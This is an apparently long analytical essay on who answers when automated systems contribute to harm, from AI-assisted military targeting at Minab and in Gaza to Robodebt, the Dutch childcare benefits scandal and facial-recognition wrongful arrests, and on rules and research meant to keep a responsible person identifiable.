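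This doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school. An officer can aim precisely at a building he believes belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, and that belief could clear him of a crime that requires intent. News reports also describe the alleged crime differently. Gulf News quotes a UN statement about "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes the mission's phrase "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Under either description, "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict.

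Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to take precautions doesn't depend on proving what one officer intended. The reported satellite images support the argument, since checking a commercial photograph was feasible years before the war.

The White House and the State Department rejected the UN's findings. Trump had at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missile was American. As of June, the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the nearby base.

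### Questions in Washington

More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the military was limiting civilian casualties in Iran and what role AI played in selecting targets. In July 2026, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

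At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. The experiments on automation bias and the reported use of Maven before Minab both support this concern. But the Pentagon was withholding its investigation, so the hearing could not establish what happened at Minab.

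On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the investigation's status and for a public release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date, although officials had told Bloomberg that the investigation's report had been almost complete for months. CNN reported a separate delay to an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

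The lawyer Oona Hathaway and two colleagues then proposed, in Just Security, questions that lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026, *Questions for Congress*).

For Minab, lawmakers could usefully ask who last confirmed that the site was military and when, what Maven displayed about the age of that information, and whether the approving officer opened a recent image. They could also ask how many of the other targets on the first day came from records of the same age. Officials could not answer these questions with a general assurance that "a human was in the loop."

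### What blocked accountability

Secrecy hindered accountability most in Somalia. If nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven, relatives can't find out whether it contributed to a death, and researchers can't compare its record with that of human analysts. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the Israeli army's account of Lavender. Armies have some good reasons to hide how they find targets, since an enemy could use the details to avoid detection. But they could let independent investigators with security clearance see the records, and they could disclose, years after a strike, whether AI contributed to it.

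A lack of records is a different problem, and it seems less important in Minab, where investigators apparently had enough material to trace the error. The reports mention a database entry, a 2019 note by an analyst, satellite images and warnings in the targeting platform. In Gaza, a system that scores people presumably keeps some record of the scores, but officers who spent 20 seconds on a target probably did not write down their reasons.

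Even with full access, prosecutors would face legal limits. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a naval building probably committed no war crime. The ICC would also struggle to try anyone over Minab, since neither Iran nor the United States is a member. The court claims jurisdiction over Gaza, and in November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Its public summary of the case focuses on starvation and the denial of aid and does not mention AI. An army can still dismiss someone for carelessness despite these limits on prosecution.

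That makes political will the most convincing explanation for the lack of consequences in Minab. The government chose not to publish a nearly finished inquiry, and its president first blamed the enemy. The dismissals after the World Central Kitchen strike and the Belgrade bombing show that governments can punish individuals under enough outside pressure. The American military also punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike, where people chose the target without AI.

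If the officers' accounts are right, AI itself made responsibility harder to trace mainly in Gaza. An officer who doesn't know why Lavender chose a name can't explain the choice to an investigator, and the reasons may be hard to recover from the model. In Minab, the crucial error was an old label in a database, which anyone could understand. Maven reportedly moved that label onto a target list quickly and made people less inclined to question it.

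## Who answered when agencies automated debt collection, fraud checks and arrests?

People harmed by a benefits agency or a police force can usually sue in their own country's courts, ask for their files and complain to a member of parliament. Families in Minab and Gaza lack these options. As a result, the public knows a lot about how officials in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States used automated decisions, and often knows their names.

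### Robodebt: dividing a year by 26

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a year. The system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income unless they proved otherwise.

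Suppose Mia earns $1,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. Then she loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The system divides her $13,000 by 26 and counts $500 as her income in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. It bills her for $2,600 and can add a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

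Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford told ANU Reporter that since 1980 Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work. So the government had encouraged the irregular earnings that its system later treated as a sign of overpayment.

Robodebt is a useful comparison because it was not AI. It learned nothing from data, and anyone with a calculator could check its sums. Officials still took more than four years to find and fix its error, which suggests that difficulty understanding software is not the main reason people lose track of who is responsible.

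Robodebt also replaced human judgement, as AI often does. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, describes the change in an overview republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers what they had paid. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process about 867,000 mismatches with as few staff as possible, and claimants had to find the evidence themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to claimants.

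### Warnings and replies

Officials had many chances to stop.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | A cabinet paper in March 2015 left out averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| Around New Year 2017 | Journalists and a welfare group described plainly false debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
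| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice | Officials gave him a false explanation, and he accepted the scheme |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | The department fixed those cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not allowed | Officials left the advice as a draft |
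| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal cases show how an agency can hide one large error by treating it as many small ones. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal against them, so one claimant's win could not help the next. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.75 billion in debts.

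### The officials who were named

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led it, used a sealed chapter to name people she wanted other bodies to investigate. The public could not read the chapter for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily.

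Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. An inspector then found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a deputy took over the case. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the results.

| Person | Position at the time | Ruling in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | Senior manager, Human Services | Corrupt: he told officials in another department in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging |
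| Serena Wilson | Senior official, Social Services | Corrupt: she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Not corrupt |
| Annette Musolino | Chief lawyer, Human Services | Not corrupt |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services, later prime minister | Not corrupt |

The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it thought the admissible evidence was too weak. Its power to force witnesses to answer questions helped it establish what the two had done, but prosecutors could not use the key admissions that its investigation produced.

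Morrison's defence is much like that of an officer who has 20 seconds to check each target. The Royal Commission had suspected that he knew the cabinet paper was misleading or chose not to find out. He replied that he had relied on his department and on a summary, and the anti-corruption body believed him. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his budget submission, and ministers had too little time to examine each one. The body accepted that a minister is "ultimately responsible" for what he presents to cabinet, but not that an error in it means he failed personally, so Morrison was answerable for the mistake without deserving blame for it. No software was involved in that approval. Ministers had built a process in which nobody at the top was expected to check, and officials who wanted to mislead them could exploit it.

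Senior civil servants had less success with the same excuse. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) describes how they repeatedly cited heavy workloads and blamed colleagues, bosses and even junior staff. The taskforce replied that leaders can delegate tasks but stay accountable for them. The commission's head said, "Simply saying 'but I wasn't told' does not cut it." The two inquiries reached different results partly because they applied different tests. The anti-corruption body was looking for dishonesty or a breach of public trust, whereas civil servants can break their code of conduct just by being careless.

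The conduct inquiries found that 12 people had broken the code 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including restarting averaging in August 2017 when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. Her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman. Neither received a penalty, because both had left the public service. If they apply to return within five years, they have to disclose the findings when asked. Only four of the 12 were still public servants. Their recommended penalties were reprimands, fines and demotions, and one retired before receiving any. The taskforce thought several of those who had left might have lost their jobs if they had stayed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended a formal disciplinary declaration for former staff in this position.

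### What the documents were worth

Robodebt's victims sued the government and settled, and they received about $112 million in 2022. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, before the Royal Commission published its findings. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known income averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

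The victims' lawyers reopened the case and alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million in compensation (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of $3,800 each. The judgment summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists "ministerial incompetence" and "fiasco in public administration" among its subjects and connects the end of the first settlement to the new evidence. Access to internal records therefore made a large difference to what victims received. But taxpayers paid the compensation, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether any particular official had abused their powers.

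### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax service did use a system that learned from data. It trained a model on past applications for childcare benefit that staff had judged correct or incorrect. From 2013, the model scored new applications on how likely they were to contain errors, and staff reviewed the ones with the highest scores. For several years, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that caseworkers had to look for problems in high-scoring applications without any explanation of why the scores were high.

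The model affected which parents came under suspicion, but people decided what happened to them. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. Suppose a mother received €11,000 in benefits towards costs of €12,000, but could document only €900 of the €1,000 she had to pay herself. Tax officials could have reduced her benefit slightly, but in such cases they often demanded back the full €11,000. They also labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which kept them from getting an ordinary repayment plan.

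Some of the worst cases didn't depend on the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of families because it suspected the agency that arranged their childminders. The team treated all the parents as guilty and left each of them to prove their innocence.

Others could have stopped this:

- **Members of parliament** had passed a strict benefits law with little room for hardship, and many demanded tougher action after a fraud by Bulgarian gangs made headlines in 2013.
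- **The judges** of the country's highest general administrative court accepted for years that the law required parents to repay everything. They changed their interpretation in October 2019 and later apologised.
- **The tax service's managers** received a memo in 2017 from one of their own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, who advised that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. They did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

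Each group could blame another. Officials could say that the courts had approved the repayments, and judges could say that parliament had written the law. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 rejected these excuses and found that ministers, legislators and judges had all helped to violate basic principles of the rule of law. The finding was fair, but it did not specify how much each person had contributed. A second inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2024.

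The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party, and Eric Wiebes, who had overseen the tax service, left politics. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. A collective resignation leaves unanswered Thompson's question of what each person did. Voters could have removed Rutte, but they had to judge him on everything else at the same time.

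Nobody went to prison. In 2020 the Dutch finance ministry reported its own tax service to prosecutors for suspected discrimination and for demanding money it was not owed. In January 2021 the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation, because they saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime and the tax service shares the state's immunity from prosecution. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax service €2.75 million for using nationality in discriminatory ways and €3.7 million for running an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines in effect moved money from one part of the state to another, and taxpayers also funded the compensation of at least €30,000 promised to each recognised victim.

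### How a lead became an arrest in Detroit

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. The software ranks the most similar faces. It can produce a list even if the suspect isn't in the database, so the top result may be an innocent person who resembles the suspect.

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A state police analyst searched for his face using a still from the security video, and the results included an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. The analyst's report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

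A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams. The detective requested an arrest warrant and, according to Williams's lawsuit, did not mention that the witness had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate signed the warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

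The line-up added little new evidence because it mostly repeated the software's search. The software had looked for someone who resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then had to say who in the line-up resembled him most. The better the software is at finding lookalikes, the more likely a witness is to choose the wrong man. An alibi or a phone record could have been an independent check.

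Williams says that when he held the picture beside his face, a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The detective was treating the arrest as the software's decision, although the analyst had told police in a report not to arrest anyone based on the software's output. Detroit's police chief instead blamed sloppy detective work, which was more accurate.

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed to review its earlier cases. It also agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition match or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The settlement included no punishment for anyone involved. In February 2023, before the settlement, Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

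### Six months in jail

In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank theft there, and she spent about six months in jail. Bank records helped clear her, and police acknowledged errors in the investigation, according to Lacsina's *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

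Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as enough reason to arrest her and had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software. No court has yet decided who was at fault. But the bank records that cleared her presumably existed when police sought her arrest, so somebody could have asked for them before she spent months in jail.

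A federal court in Kentucky has gone further in a similar case. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. In November 2026 the judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

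This keeps a named person answerable for relying on software. According to the complaint, Kilmer's department told officers to treat matches only as leads. If so, he is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, since he could have followed the policy and looked for other evidence. A detective whose department never explained the software's limits has a better excuse. In *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, Burt (2026) writes that the police department's liability in a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, depends largely on how it trained its officers.

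Even a detective who loses such a case will probably not pay much himself. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that American police officers personally paid about 0.02% of the money people won in civil rights cases against the police, and employers and insurers paid the rest.

### Known names, light consequences

| | Did the software make responsibility hard to trace? | Who paid victims | Consequences for individuals |
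|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, the formula was simple | Australian taxpayers | Two corruption findings, 12 people in breach of the code, a few minor penalties |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly, because caseworkers could not see the reasons for a score | Dutch taxpayers | Resignations but no convictions |
| Robert Williams | Hardly, because the later steps left records | The city of Detroit | None under the settlement |
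| Angela Lipps | Unclear until the court has examined the records | Nobody yet | None known |

Opaque software therefore explains little of the failure of accountability in these cases. Robodebt used no opaque software, yet senior officials still blamed each other. In the Netherlands, the model hid why a parent had come under suspicion, but not who demanded the money back or who upheld the demand. In Detroit, the software may have ranked faces in ways no detective could explain, but the detective chose the witness.

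Automation contributed more by increasing the number of decisions and removing the people who might have noticed a mistake. Before Robodebt, an employee who checked Mia's payslips would have seen that she had worked only half the year. Under Robodebt, frontline staff still raised concerns, but managers didn't listen. Senior officials received warnings and could have acted on them, so this is a different problem from a responsibility gap.

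These cases may make civilian agencies look better at identifying who was responsible than they usually are. All of them became public because victims, lawyers or journalists persisted. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, but some people who accept a plea bargain may never learn that software suggested their name. In the Netherlands, some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

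Even so, outsiders learned far more about these decisions than about the strikes in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, because investigators could compel evidence, victims could go to court and governments eventually published the results. They also relied on staff who were willing to talk. In July 2026 an employee of Services Australia, which took over from the department that ran Robodebt, alleged that the agency had mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

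## Which rules keep a responsible person identifiable?

It took a Royal Commission and an anti-corruption inquiry to establish which Australian officials had misled others about Robodebt, and the public still doesn't know who approved the strike on the school in Minab. Investigators would have an easier job if the rules settled beforehand who would answer for what. A rule that does this should pass five tests:

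- **A name.** Before anyone uses the system, the rule identifies one person, or the holder of one office, who will answer for a given part of the decision.
- **Knowledge and time.** That person knows how the system tends to fail, can see the evidence and has long enough to check it.
- **Power to refuse.** They can reject a recommendation, or stop using the system, without putting their career at risk.
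- **A record.** Someone keeps what the system recommended, what the person looked at and what they decided, and investigators can get it.
- **Consequences.** If the person fails in their duty, somebody can impose a penalty that matters to them.

Rules can keep someone accountable by naming who approves each decision, recording what they did and setting consequences for mistakes. This is fair only if the person also has enough information, enough time and the power to refuse, because otherwise they can't foresee or control the outcome. If an army punishes the named approving officer for every mistake but gives him 20 seconds per target, its rules make him a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

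### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, most clearly identifies who is responsible. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive these reviews, which is also a decision by one identifiable person.

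Before troops get the weapon, the officials must confirm, among other things, that operators understand its limits and that someone is monitoring for changes in its data or surroundings that could make it fail. If it later kills the wrong people because nobody was monitoring it, investigators know which officials confirmed that the monitoring was in place.

The directive is much vaguer about individual strikes. People who authorise, direct or operate such a weapon must use "appropriate care", but the text doesn't divide the responsibility among them. It requires training and a readable display, but sets no minimum time for a decision. The technology must be "auditable", but the directive doesn't clearly require a log of why a weapon selected each target. It sets no penalties, so any punishment has to come from ordinary military discipline or criminal law. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised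 the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.

More seriously for the strike chain, the directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews. The software that recommended the baker as a target could therefore probably go into use without any of these signatures. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, police or border guards either. Outsiders also struggle to check whether the reviews work. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon stayed quiet about them after it updated the directive.

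The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of early September 2026 for updating the 2023 text and requires a yearly review. It also makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but that clause would help little when a family is killed abroad.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's 2023 text, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human input. The official added that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", which could mean anyone from a sergeant to the president.

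Congress may fill some of the gaps. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. These measures would greatly improve the record, but the draft gives commanders and operators "ultimate human responsibility" without dividing it between them. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut two thirds of the funding for the office that has to check the tests.

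The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing for treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Either change could bring the baker's case under the directive. Another text, collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the defence secretary to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

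### Britain's responsible officers

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader policy, JSP 936, which covers AI throughout the armed forces, not just in weapons. The standard in its November 2024 version is "appropriate human oversight", according to an essay on the Australian Army website. That is no more precise than the American phrase, but the policy also requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether the organisation's AI projects follow the ministry's ethical principles.

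These officers resemble the overseers Thompson wanted, whose job is to find an organisation's flaws before those flaws hurt anyone. If Britain had bought the system that recommended the baker, a senior officer should have asked why the supplier had tested it on so few people from the region, and investigators would know to question her if she hadn't.

She would be the wrong person to ask about the baker's file, though, because she oversees many projects and probably never sees a target. Somebody else must therefore answer for each strike. JSP 936 is also internal policy and, unlike a criminal law, sets no penalty if she fails.

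### European rules for civilian agencies

The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk many systems that help police identify suspects or help agencies decide who gets benefits. It doesn't apply to systems that armies use only for military purposes.

An agency that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and must give them the necessary support. The supplier must design the system so that these overseers can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The system must also log events automatically, and the agency must keep the logs for at least six months. As written, these rules cover most of the five tests. The main omission is a minimum time for each review, because the required "support" could mean twenty minutes per file or only access to a help desk.

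The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching a face in a video. Nobody may act on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify them. If Detroit had followed this rule, Robert Williams could have learned who confirmed that he was the man in the shop.

It is less clear whether two reviewers would have saved him from arrest. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if both compare the same blurry still with the same licence photo, the resemblance may fool them both, and the figure could stay near one in five. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people working alone with crews of two in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely as people working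 alone to miss problems that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

A second reviewer would help more with different evidence, such as phone records or an alibi. The Act partly reflects this by barring police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded images. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, from the two-person rule if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

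The penalties fall on organisations. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems, while each country decides how far to fine its own public agencies. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency that sent penalty letters without human review would need such a law.

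Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so agencies could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The judges ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when refusing a loan. By that reasoning, an agency might break Article 22 if its caseworkers simply accept the software's recommendations.

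Article 22 protects claimants better than it identifies a responsible person. A claimant may get a human to reconsider her case, but the agency doesn't have to have named that human beforehand. The organisation pays any fine, as the Dutch tax service did. Police work on crime falls under a separate directive, and military operations are outside EU data protection law.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

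Armies therefore need rules of their own, and governments have been discussing some at the United Nations since 2013. In 2019 the countries in the talks agreed on principles, including that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that autonomous weapons should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The draft text that experts have since negotiated builds on these principles.

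This wording prevents a state from using "the system did it" as an excuse, but it does little to identify the person responsible. Every army already has a chain of command, yet the families of the children killed in Minab still don't know who in that chain approved the strike. A more useful clause would require each state to record who authorised the weapon's use, for what area and for how long, and to give that record to an independent investigator after civilian deaths.

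Such a clause is now possible. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw them up, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Governments have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

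Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only recommends targets. Countries have discussed military AI more broadly in a separate UN process, and Human Rights Watch (2026) prepared recommendations for it in June.

### Paying victims without proving fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will sometimes seriously violate the law of war without anyone intending it or being reckless, so nobody will be guilty of a war crime. She proposes that the state should then have to compensate the victims, whether or not anyone was at fault. She takes the term "war torts" from tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm without a criminal conviction.

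Space law offers a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if the launch was flawless. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Both satellites and autonomous weapons let a state impose a risk on strangers who can't control it or easily prove what went wrong.

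If the rule also covered software that recommends targets, the baker's relatives could win compensation even if a phone company had reassigned his number overnight without telling the army. In that case, no one would deserve blame, but the family would still need money.

Liability could also make armies more careful. Suppose the state had to pay $100,000 for each civilian killed by mistake, and an hour of an officer's time cost $100. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations would cost about $33,000, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented a single death. But governments don't fight wars to save money, and they may decide that speed is worth the compensation. Taxpayers would pay that compensation, as they did in Australia and the Netherlands.

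War torts do not identify a responsible person, because they are designed to work without one. They could also make it harder to find out what happened, if a government pays quickly to avoid an inquiry. The proposal would be better if a claim also gave the family's lawyers, or at least an investigator with a security clearance, the right to see the records. Families would then get compensation without having to prove fault, and an army could still discipline an officer who never opened the file.

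### What British bankers have to sign

Britain's banking rules are meant to solve almost the opposite problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could fine banks but rarely managed to punish the people who ran them. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Senior officials involved in Robodebt later made similar excuses.

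Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has needed the regulators' approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The bank must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the scheme began.

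The case of the bank TSB closely resembles the problem of relying on a supplier's tests. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and the move left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. He had to question the assurances he received, though he didn't have to understand every line of code.

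An army could give a similar statement to the commander who puts a targeting system into use. It might cover the cut-off score, the number of reviewers, the time they get and the age of the data. Before the Minab strike, military staff and the software's maker reportedly each left it to the other to check old intelligence. Anyone drawing up a map of duties would have had to name someone to check that target records were up to date.

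In practice, regulators have punished few senior managers under the scheme, and in 2025 the government proposed simplifying its rules. The scheme would also be harder to apply to an army than to a bank, because banks have outside regulators who can demand their records. A defence ministry that both writes the statements and decides whether anyone has broken them could easily excuse its own breaches.

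### Does expecting to answer change a decision?

These rules would be worth having just to help investigators afterwards. They would be more valuable if people also make better decisions when they expect to have to explain them.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer of the problems the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions than students who expected to justify nothing or something else, such as how fast they responded. An army that questions its officers mainly about how many files they finish should therefore not expect them to catch more mistakes.

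Telling professional pilots they would be accountable, however, made no clear difference to their errors in an earlier study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998). Perhaps the pilots already expected to answer for their flying, so another reminder added nothing. Those who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this doesn't show that the feeling made them careful, because more careful pilots may also be more likely to feel accountable.

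In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many experiments and concluded that accountability often fails to improve judgement. It encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their decision.

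People tend to give their audience what they know it wants, so an officer may become more compliant if he has to answer to a commander who wants 200 approvals a day. People also tend to defend a decision if they learn only after committing to it that they will have to explain it. An officer who first hears of an inquiry after the baker's death has a strong reason to look for evidence that the baker was a fighter.

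There is less evidence about decisions to kill. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* (Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues, 2022) gave Israelis eight short scenarios, based on real events, in which someone might be about to carry out an attack. Participants had to decide whether to shoot to kill. In the first study, 73 Jewish-Israeli students either expected another researcher to interview them about their reasons or believed that their answers would stay anonymous.

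Students who expected an interview chose to shoot less often. The difference came from students who had said they would feel little shame if their own side accidentally killed civilians. The others were cautious whether or not they expected an interview, perhaps because they already imagined having to justify themselves.

The second study recruited 157 Israeli soldiers and officers, most of them on trains to their bases. Half wrote about times when the army had debriefed them after an event, and half wrote about physical exercise. Among soldiers who expected to feel little shame, those who had written about debriefings chose to shoot about 0.8 fewer times out of eight than those who had written about exercise, a marginal result (p = 0.09). Among soldiers who expected to feel a lot of shame, those who had written about debriefings chose to shoot slightly more often, but the difference could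 easily be due to chance.

The soldiers' results are weak evidence for or against accountability. Remembering a debriefing isn't the same as expecting one, so expecting one might still work. Schori-Eyal and colleagues also counted any decision to shoot as a mistake in seven of the eight scenarios, so they measured people's caution rather than their ability to tell attackers from bystanders. Nobody in either study received advice from an AI.

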